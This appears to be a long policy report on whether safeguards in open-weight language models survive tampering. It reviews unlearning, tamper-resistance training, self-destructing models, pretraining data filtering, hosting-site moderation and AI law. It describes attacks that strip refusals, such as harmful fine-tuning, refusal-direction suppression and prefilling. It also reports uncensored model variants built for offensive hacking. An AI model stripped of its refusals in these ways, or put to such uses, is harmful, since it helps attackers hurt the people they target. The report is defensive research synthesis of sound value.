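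Saxe, who runs a security company, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers in computer security, though he expects the balance to keep changing. He says defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on tricking people and on flaws that are already public. The Center for AI Safety believes attackers generally have the advantage. In its example, AI could help develop a vaccine after somebody released a deadly pathogen, but the response would still take so long that many people would die.

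Both could be right about their own fields. A software company can send out a fix within hours of finding a flaw, even if some customers are slow to install it. A vaccine maker has to test its product, manufacture it and get it to people while the disease is spreading.

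## Can safeguards be built to survive tampering?

Defenders would have an easier job if published models were harder to put to harmful use. Developers have to build that protection into the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove safeguards outside them. In the FAR.AI formula, $E = A \times C$, a model's effective dangerous capability ($E$) is its knowledge ($A$) multiplied by its willingness to help ($C$). Developers can try to keep $C$ low by making refusals permanent, or keep $A$ low by leaving the model without dangerous knowledge.

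Neither approach is reliable yet. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes users can make to a model. But some last much longer than others, and the most durable so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

### Removing knowledge after training

**Unlearning** is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. In RMU, a well-known method, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity turns to noise when it processes text on the unwanted subject and stays the same for all other text.

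*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity fell from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the model in 26 ways to restore the knowledge, and its score rose to an average of 64.9 per cent.

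RMU seems mostly to have made the knowledge harder to reach. A model that had lost it would have had to learn it again from the beginning. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised in a way that lets anyone remove one subject cleanly. Casper and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo even the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps.

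Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal to teach models false information about hazardous procedures, so that a user who gets past the refusals receives incorrect instructions. So far, the false information does not carry over reliably to answers to related questions, and it can distort the model's answers on other topics.

### Training against simulated attacks

Unlearning fails because the developer trains the model to be safe as it stands, and the attacker then changes it. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model to stay safe after an attack. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

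$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta).$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack drawn at random from a collection, and $a(\theta)$ denotes the weights it would produce. $L_{\text{safety}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages it over the attacks. $L_{\text{ability}}$ is low if the released model keeps its ordinary skills. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

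TAR training starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 rounds, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how safe the copy still is. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. Calculating exactly how each adjustment would affect the attacked copy would take too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

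The choice of $L_{\text{safety}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise the loss sharply for the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

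The table gives the share of questions that each version of Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

| Subject | Version | Before attacks | After attacks (average) | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| | RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| | TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
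| | RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| | TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| | RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| | TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than unlearning in these tests, but it lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, so honest users would get a noticeably worse model. The method also did less to protect refusals than to suppress knowledge. After tampering, the TAR model still gave harmful answers in 63.9 per cent of attempts to elicit them, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama. TAR was also weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training.

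### Models that break when retrained

A developer can instead let the attacker succeed and make the result worthless. One such method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that any step towards harmful answers is also a step away from competence. If an attacker fine-tunes the model to reduce its loss on harmful examples, $L_h$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its loss on ordinary tasks, $L_o$, by approximately

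$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_o \cdot \nabla L_h.$$

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions, which makes their product negative and the change in $L_o$ positive. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, and $\eta$ is 0.1, each step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08.

The approximation holds only near the weights that the developer released. As the attacker keeps training the model, it moves away from that point and the gradients change, so the trap may stop working. Other versions of the idea train the model to collapse into repeating an error message after a simulated attack, or to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. The hope is that undoing this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

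### What happened when others tested the defences

Casper and colleagues compared the claims made for such defences with what outside testers found. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps. The difference in units exaggerates the gap, since 500 steps with 16 examples each would use 8,000 examples. But outside tests have also overturned some published results. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team did this for TAR by changing details of the attack, some as minor as the random seed.

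#### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every defence in the same way. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had special defences, and searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a persistent attacker might. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer them competently is of little use to a criminal.

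Under attack, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR did best among the defended versions of Llama 3 8B, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary Llama. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

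Bigger models were no safer. In a smaller set of tests, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

The defences gave some protection against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this purpose, it cut the resulting harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength fine-tuning still raised the score of every model they had tuned this way to at least 0.82. Such methods are therefore poor protection against criminals, but they may help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples.

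#### Longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. All 72 models ended up more harmful than they had been at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

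Even a small rise in harmfulness counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it had already reduced Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. The models designed to self-destruct when tampered with mostly failed to do so. In one self-destructing version of Zephyr, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521, while the model lost only about an eighth of its general ability.

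Their explanation applies well beyond these six. Each defence prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or a small change in the weights. The developer has to set those limits before release, and an attacker can then exceed them, for example by running 2,000 training steps on a model defended against 1,000.

#### Tampering without training

A safeguard triggered by retraining does not stop attacks that leave the model's training unchanged. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM and TAR against prefilling and suppressing the refusal direction, two attacks that require no training. On one set of harmful requests, the SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2 per cent before the attack and 73 per cent after its refusal direction was suppressed. TAR held up better, with compliance rising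 from 5 to 26 per cent, while the undefended model's compliance rose from 13 to 85 per cent.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. They also found that adding this kind of attack to the training reduced its success by 10 to 20 per cent, leaving most of the problem unsolved. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reached a similar conclusion about a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard.

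These defences all failed because the models still contained the dangerous knowledge, and each defence blocked only one way of getting at it.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. They measured the effect with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

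The filter works in two stages. A simple program first searches each document for a list of technical terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need another check and went straight into the training data. A small language model then processes the rest and estimates whether each document is really about the unwanted subject. For example, it would keep a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but remove a paper on how a pathogen becomes more dangerous.

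Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip per hour. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training it skipped the second stage and threw out every document that the word search had caught, 8.4 per cent of the total. A milder version of the filter used the second stage only for the last 50 billion tokens.

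The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biothreat questions that did not list possible answers. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences the team added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled the defences added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

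O'Brien's team ran these attacks on its own models, and TamperBench covered only defences that work through refusals. The models were also small, had not been trained as chat assistants, and answered only short questions. The result needs the kind of outside testing in which TAR did so badly.

#### Filtering in other models

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for something dangerous, from models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They tested filtering out whole documents and filtering out individual tokens, which could remove a sentence about disease from an article on farming and keep the rest. With token filtering, their largest model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. With document filtering, it was only as poor as one trained with about 30 times less. Both methods had a greater effect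 on larger models.

They also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the medical knowledge. The model with token filtering needed 13 times as much training text as a model that had unlearned the knowledge with RMU, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the unlearning method used for comparison, and it is not clear which difference matters most.

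Filtering worked less well in the specialised models that biologists use. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that predict a protein's building blocks the way a language model predicts words, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left them about as good at other tasks. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

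The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000 to restore, which would deter a hobbyist but not an organised group.

#### Why results differ so much

Weak filtering of training data may achieve nothing, as OpenAI found when it removed about half of several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take this to suggest that filtering's success depends on how it is done. A model trained on trillions of words can probably learn a fact from the remaining half of the documents, so a filter has to catch nearly all the documents that contain it.

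Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because a technical fact appears in only a small share of documents, and a model that has not seen those documents cannot guess it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no exact information, so a model can learn it from a few examples. A filtered model may therefore be willing to help a terrorist but give inaccurate advice.

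#### Information that users supply

The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers. Their filtered models did poorly from memory but well when given a passage containing the answer. A user can therefore replace much of what the filter removed by giving the model a search tool or a folder of papers.

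The team found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the passage, and they withstood the other attacks better than models with either defence alone. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages.

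A model that can look up a subject may still be less dangerous than one that has learned it. Human experts are better than novices at finding the right paper and noticing its errors. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct tests on large ones.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

A developer can leave most text about dangerous pathogens out of a general-purpose model's training data without most customers noticing. This text is a small part of the data, and people who use the model to write letters or plan holidays never need it. Leaving it out makes the model less useful to a small group that includes vaccine developers.

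Hacking knowledge can't be cleanly separated from ordinary programming knowledge. To find a security flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and where it could go wrong, and a programmer needs the same understanding to fix it. A developer who removed everything that teaches this skill would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, one of the main reasons people use it. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering.

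In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, general faults such as poor planning limited how well the model could hack. If general competence is the limit, making a model better at ordinary work also makes it better at hacking, whatever its developer leaves out of the training data.

A developer can still decline to train a model specifically to write exploits. That would probably delay the ability more than prevent it, and it would make the model less useful to defenders.

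Maiwald and colleagues describe other methods, which steer knowledge of a subject into one small part of a model's weights during training. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the model and keep the complete version for customers it trusts. Like filtering, this would suit biology better than hacking, because a skill the model needs everywhere is hard to confine to one part of the weights.

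### What a higher cost is worth

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make tampering sufficiently burdensome. They are unsure whether even this is possible. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps already has nearly everything needed for 10,000.

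Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run long enough to reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, assuming the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle, because a set of harmless research data and test questions on similar subjects cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise. For the protein models, however, most of the missing data was already public.

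How well a high cost prevents misuse depends on whether people share the models they restore. Suppose that 1,000 people want a restored model but only three can afford to make one. If all three keep their models private, the cost has stopped 99.7 per cent of the misuse. But if each has a 20 per cent chance of posting theirs online, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will ($1 - 0.8^3$), and everyone else can then get it for free. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high cost works better against a small group of secretive terrorists than against enthusiasts who enjoy publishing uncensored models. It still helps against enthusiasts, who have less reason to spend $100,000 on something they give away.

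An attacker can also choose a different model. If $c_{\text{tamper}}$ is the cost of restoring a defended model and $c_{\text{other}}$ the cost of getting the same help elsewhere, the attacker has to pay only

$$\min(c_{\text{tamper}},\, c_{\text{other}}).$$

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody will spend a large fraction of a model's original training cost on removing its safeguards, because the attacker could instead train a new model without any. In practice, the most an attacker would spend is much lower, because a rival developer's undefended model is free to download. A defence that costs $100,000 to remove offers little protection once somebody publishes an equally capable model whose refusals can be removed for $5.

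A single developer that filters its training data therefore delays misuse, perhaps by a few months if its model is well ahead of other open ones. The delay could be longer if most of the leading publishers filtered their data in the same way, and they could easily afford to, since filtering costs less than 1 per cent as much as training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both training-data curation and tamper-resistant unlearning among the ways to make open-weight models safer. Of the two, only curation has so far withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning without making the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

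## What can developers, hosting sites and governments still control?

No safeguard inside the weights reliably stops a determined user, so the remaining controls depend on whoever handles a model before it reaches that user. The developer decides whether to publish it, websites host the copies, other companies rent out the computers that the largest models need, and governments can set rules for all of them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

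### Before publication

A developer has the most control before anyone else has the weights. It can test the model, preferably by measuring what it can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But a test prevents harm only if a bad result would stop the release, and the company that runs the test usually also decides whether to release the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta had just released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

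#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. In its description of the model, cited by the German site KIberblick, the company said that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of building an attack. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave selected partners early access while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

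Z.ai described three kinds of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the published weights. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users but, as Axios noted, it conceded in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

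The model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. When Irregular and Anthropic tested the published model, its trained refusals still gave little protection. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in separate Anthropic tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still delayed. If Flash has much of the full model's skill at hacking, the delay protected less than it appeared to.

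Early access did give defenders some help. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But users had about two weeks to install fixes for newly found flaws before attackers could download the same model.

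#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted its model for much longer. According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing but kept the weights, so it could still cut off anyone who abused the model.

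GLM-5.3, which about equalled Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, became available for download 143 days after that announcement. Suppose that owners of vulnerable machines install a fix at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining machines become safe every $h$ days. The share still exposed after $t$ days is

$$2^{-t/h}.$$

If half of the remaining exposed machines were fixed every 30 days ($h = 30$, an invented figure), 72 per cent would still be exposed after Z.ai's two weeks and 4 per cent after Anthropic's 143 days. Real owners install fixes less regularly, and some never do. Defenders also can't start fixing a flaw until someone finds it, so they had hardly any head start on the flaws that Glasswing's members found in August.

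Anthropic chose when to end its own restriction but could not control when a rival would publish a similar model. This limits how much time any single developer can gain by waiting. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, as AISI estimates, a company that keeps its best model closed can expect a head start of about that length.

Developers of closed models can try to lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October after it reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude. The company now restricts users from editing conversation history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Such measures do not stop a laboratory from improving its models by other means, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

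### Hosting sites

After publication, the site that hosts a model can remove it or refuse altered versions. Hugging Face's policy, archived with commentary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, allows the company to take down content and suspend or close accounts. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code. At least for users in Australia, it also requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their models could produce child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to act case by case against models outside the listed categories, without defined criteria.

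The word "designed" leaves the status of most uncensored models unclear. These models also have legitimate uses, so a maker can plausibly claim to have designed one for those. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made the most popular removal method possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

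In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals suppressed, which users could get by accepting some conditions. In the uploader's own tests, this second GLM-5.3 version refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its makers claimed to have tested on ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

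The company seems to have acted on the label. That is a weak basis for moderation, since an uploader can change a title in seconds without changing the model's weights. A stricter rule about labels would probably just lead uploaders to choose blander ones. That would make uncensored models harder for curious users to find, which has some value, but also harder for researchers to count.

#### Testing models instead of reading labels

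According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face does not screen for uncensored models in advance and intervenes only when users report them. They estimate that installing a single model takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, installing the 700,000 language models on the site in June 2024 would take one machine more than 13 years. But Stokel-Walker reports that about 6,500 models carried labels in July 2026 indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and one machine could install those in about 45 days. The largest models need far more than one machine, and testing takes additional time. Still, the time and computing power required do not fully explain why the site leaves so many of the labelled models unexamined.

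A site could test whether a model refuses requests, but it would still have to decide whether to host models that don't, which Hugging Face has left open. One workable compromise would be to judge a model's ability and compliance together. A small model that writes erotica and a version of GLM-5.3 that builds exploits both lack refusals, but only the second gives criminals much that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

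Removal by one site has limited effect because deleted models turn up on other sites. The only large example with numbers involves image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that another site deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people after changing its policy in May 2025, and that users moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This is a serious failure for the people imitated. Still, roughly nine in ten of the deleted models did not reappear on Hugging Face, though some may have moved to sites that nobody checked.

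### Companies that supply the computers

A person who has downloaded a very large model still needs hardware that can run it. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop or gaming graphics card has. Many users will therefore rent, in one of two ways that give the supplier very different powers.

Some companies run open models as a service, so customers can use them without handling the weights. Such a company has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model, and Z.ai tries to make use of this in GLM-5.3's licence. According to the company noze's blog, a business that offers the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, but only if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, and exempts the small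 hosts that a criminal would be more likely to choose. The licence also explicitly permits fine-tuning.

Other companies rent out bare machines. They can check a customer's identity and respond to complaints from victims, but they don't normally see what the customer is computing. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that the bill wouldn't reveal it. Rules that apply only to very large training runs don't cover it either. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential for malicious hacking. Such a rule might expose a government building a model from scratch, but probably not a gang modifying a finished one.

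Control over computers works best against attacks that need many machines for a long time, such as a repeat of July's break-in with hundreds of agents. It has almost no effect on the small models that make up much of the supply of uncensored models, because they run on machines people already own.

### What the law covers

Most AI laws put duties on the developer of the original model. The table compares how five sets of rules, as of December 2026, apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights and to a hobbyist who removes the model's refusals.

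| Rules | Original developer | Person who removes the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some paperwork; testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | No duties as a developer unless the retraining is enormous |
| California's SB 53 | Public reports and incident reports above a computing threshold | No duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety frameworks and incident reports for large companies | No duties |
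| US federal testing framework | Open-weight models exempt | No duties |
| China's draft export controls | Possible licence before a new release | Probably exempt if the original is already public |

Ordinary criminal law still applies to someone who uses an altered model to break into a computer or defraud a pensioner. But the police have to find that person first, and removing a model's refusals is not usually an offence.

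Governments can outlaw altering a model when the purpose of the alteration is specific enough. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator intended to produce child sexual abuse material. This approach suits a tool with one illegal use, but a similar offence would be much harder to write for a language model that answers every request, since most of what it answers is legal.

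#### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 excuses developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from documenting it for regulators and for companies that build on it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

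Özcan and colleagues describe the voluntary code of practice that goes with these rules. Because a developer cannot easily monitor misuse of a model it has published, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model. That is sensible, but it moves nearly all the burden to the period before publication.

Someone who modifies a model can legally count as a developer. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on roughly 5 trillion. Training on ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 25,000 tokens, or 200 million times fewer. Suppressing the refusal direction requires no training. The Commission presumably wanted to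 spare the thousands of small companies that adapt models for honest purposes, and a threshold low enough to cover people who remove refusals would also cover all those companies.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so it applies to open releases. Hobbyists fall outside the law because they have not used anything like that much computing.

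GLM-5.3 probably escapes it too. A common estimate for the computing used in training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepLearning.AI gives $N$ for GLM-5.3 as 40 billion, a small part of its 753 billion weights. To reach California's threshold, Z.ai would have needed about 417 trillion tokens. To reach the European one, it would have needed about 42 trillion. Developers of large open models reported using between about 15 and 40 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so GLM-5.3 may be on either side of the European line, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. But the most capable open model for hacking at the time of its release very likely falls well below the threshold in California, where lawmakers chose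 a measure of size as a stand-in for danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The revenue test alone excludes nearly everyone who uploads an uncensored model. Both states could also struggle to enforce their laws against a Chinese developer with few assets in America.

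#### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government has put more effort into controlling closed models than open ones. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that an executive order in June let the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told leading companies which models this covered. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models.

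Participation is officially voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered. Xinhua reports that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities advanced sharply. Such a review would help only with models not yet released.

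Government control over closed models increased in July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government began to choose which companies could use the most advanced models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

Restrictions on closed models may make open ones more attractive. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens. A foreign company that lost access to the American models could download the Chinese one. The timing may be a coincidence, but the exemption for open models encourages developers to release them and customers to choose them, since a downloaded model can be kept.

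The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models either. In mid-October Zhou found no sign that it had put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. He instead describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. That support is not yet a high official priority, since Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. A procurement ban keeps Chinese models out of government offices, but it doesn't stop criminals from using them or anyone from altering them.

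Federal scientists test open models after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and its findings on GLM-5.3 after 20 days. These reports are useful because defenders can learn from them what to expect, but by then an attacker has had the model for about three weeks.

#### China's draft export controls

China could do more than any other government about the strongest open models, because most come from companies under its jurisdiction. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would give new open-source exports a simpler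 licensing process. Until a final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The exemption is realistic, since no export rule could retrieve GLM-5.3. It also means the draft barely applies to anyone who alters a published model, in China or elsewhere. The draft's effect will depend on how officials treat the next release. A licence requirement could let Beijing stop a dangerous model before publication, which no American agency can do for open models. But the commerce ministry has said most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and a government might use the same power mainly to keep an advantage over its rivals.

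### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. Until then, developers would offer more limited access, depending on how dangerous the model is. They object that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because there is no common standard.

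Z.ai's release looked tiered, with partners getting access first and everybody else later. The company did not say publicly what test result would have led it to extend the delay, so the schedule seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence. A stricter version would set the condition for wider release in advance. For instance, a developer might publish a model only if independent testers, after removing the safeguards, found that it could not build working exploits for current browsers, a condition GLM-5.3 would have failed.

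Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. Better safety training would not change the result, because the test begins by removing safeguards. The developer could remove the dangerous knowledge, which is feasible for some of biology but hardly at all for hacking, or delay release until the world is better defended. Özcan and colleagues want governments to fund such preparation as well as safeguards. On this view, a model might be too dangerous to publish in April but acceptable a year later, once defenders have used it to fix the flaws it can find. But the model would be outdated by then, and a Chinese company that needs openness to win customers abroad has little reason to agree to the delay.

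Giving a model's weights only to a vetted group is riskier than it sounds, because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. Outsiders who only need to use or test a model can do so on the developer's computers, where the developer can end their access.

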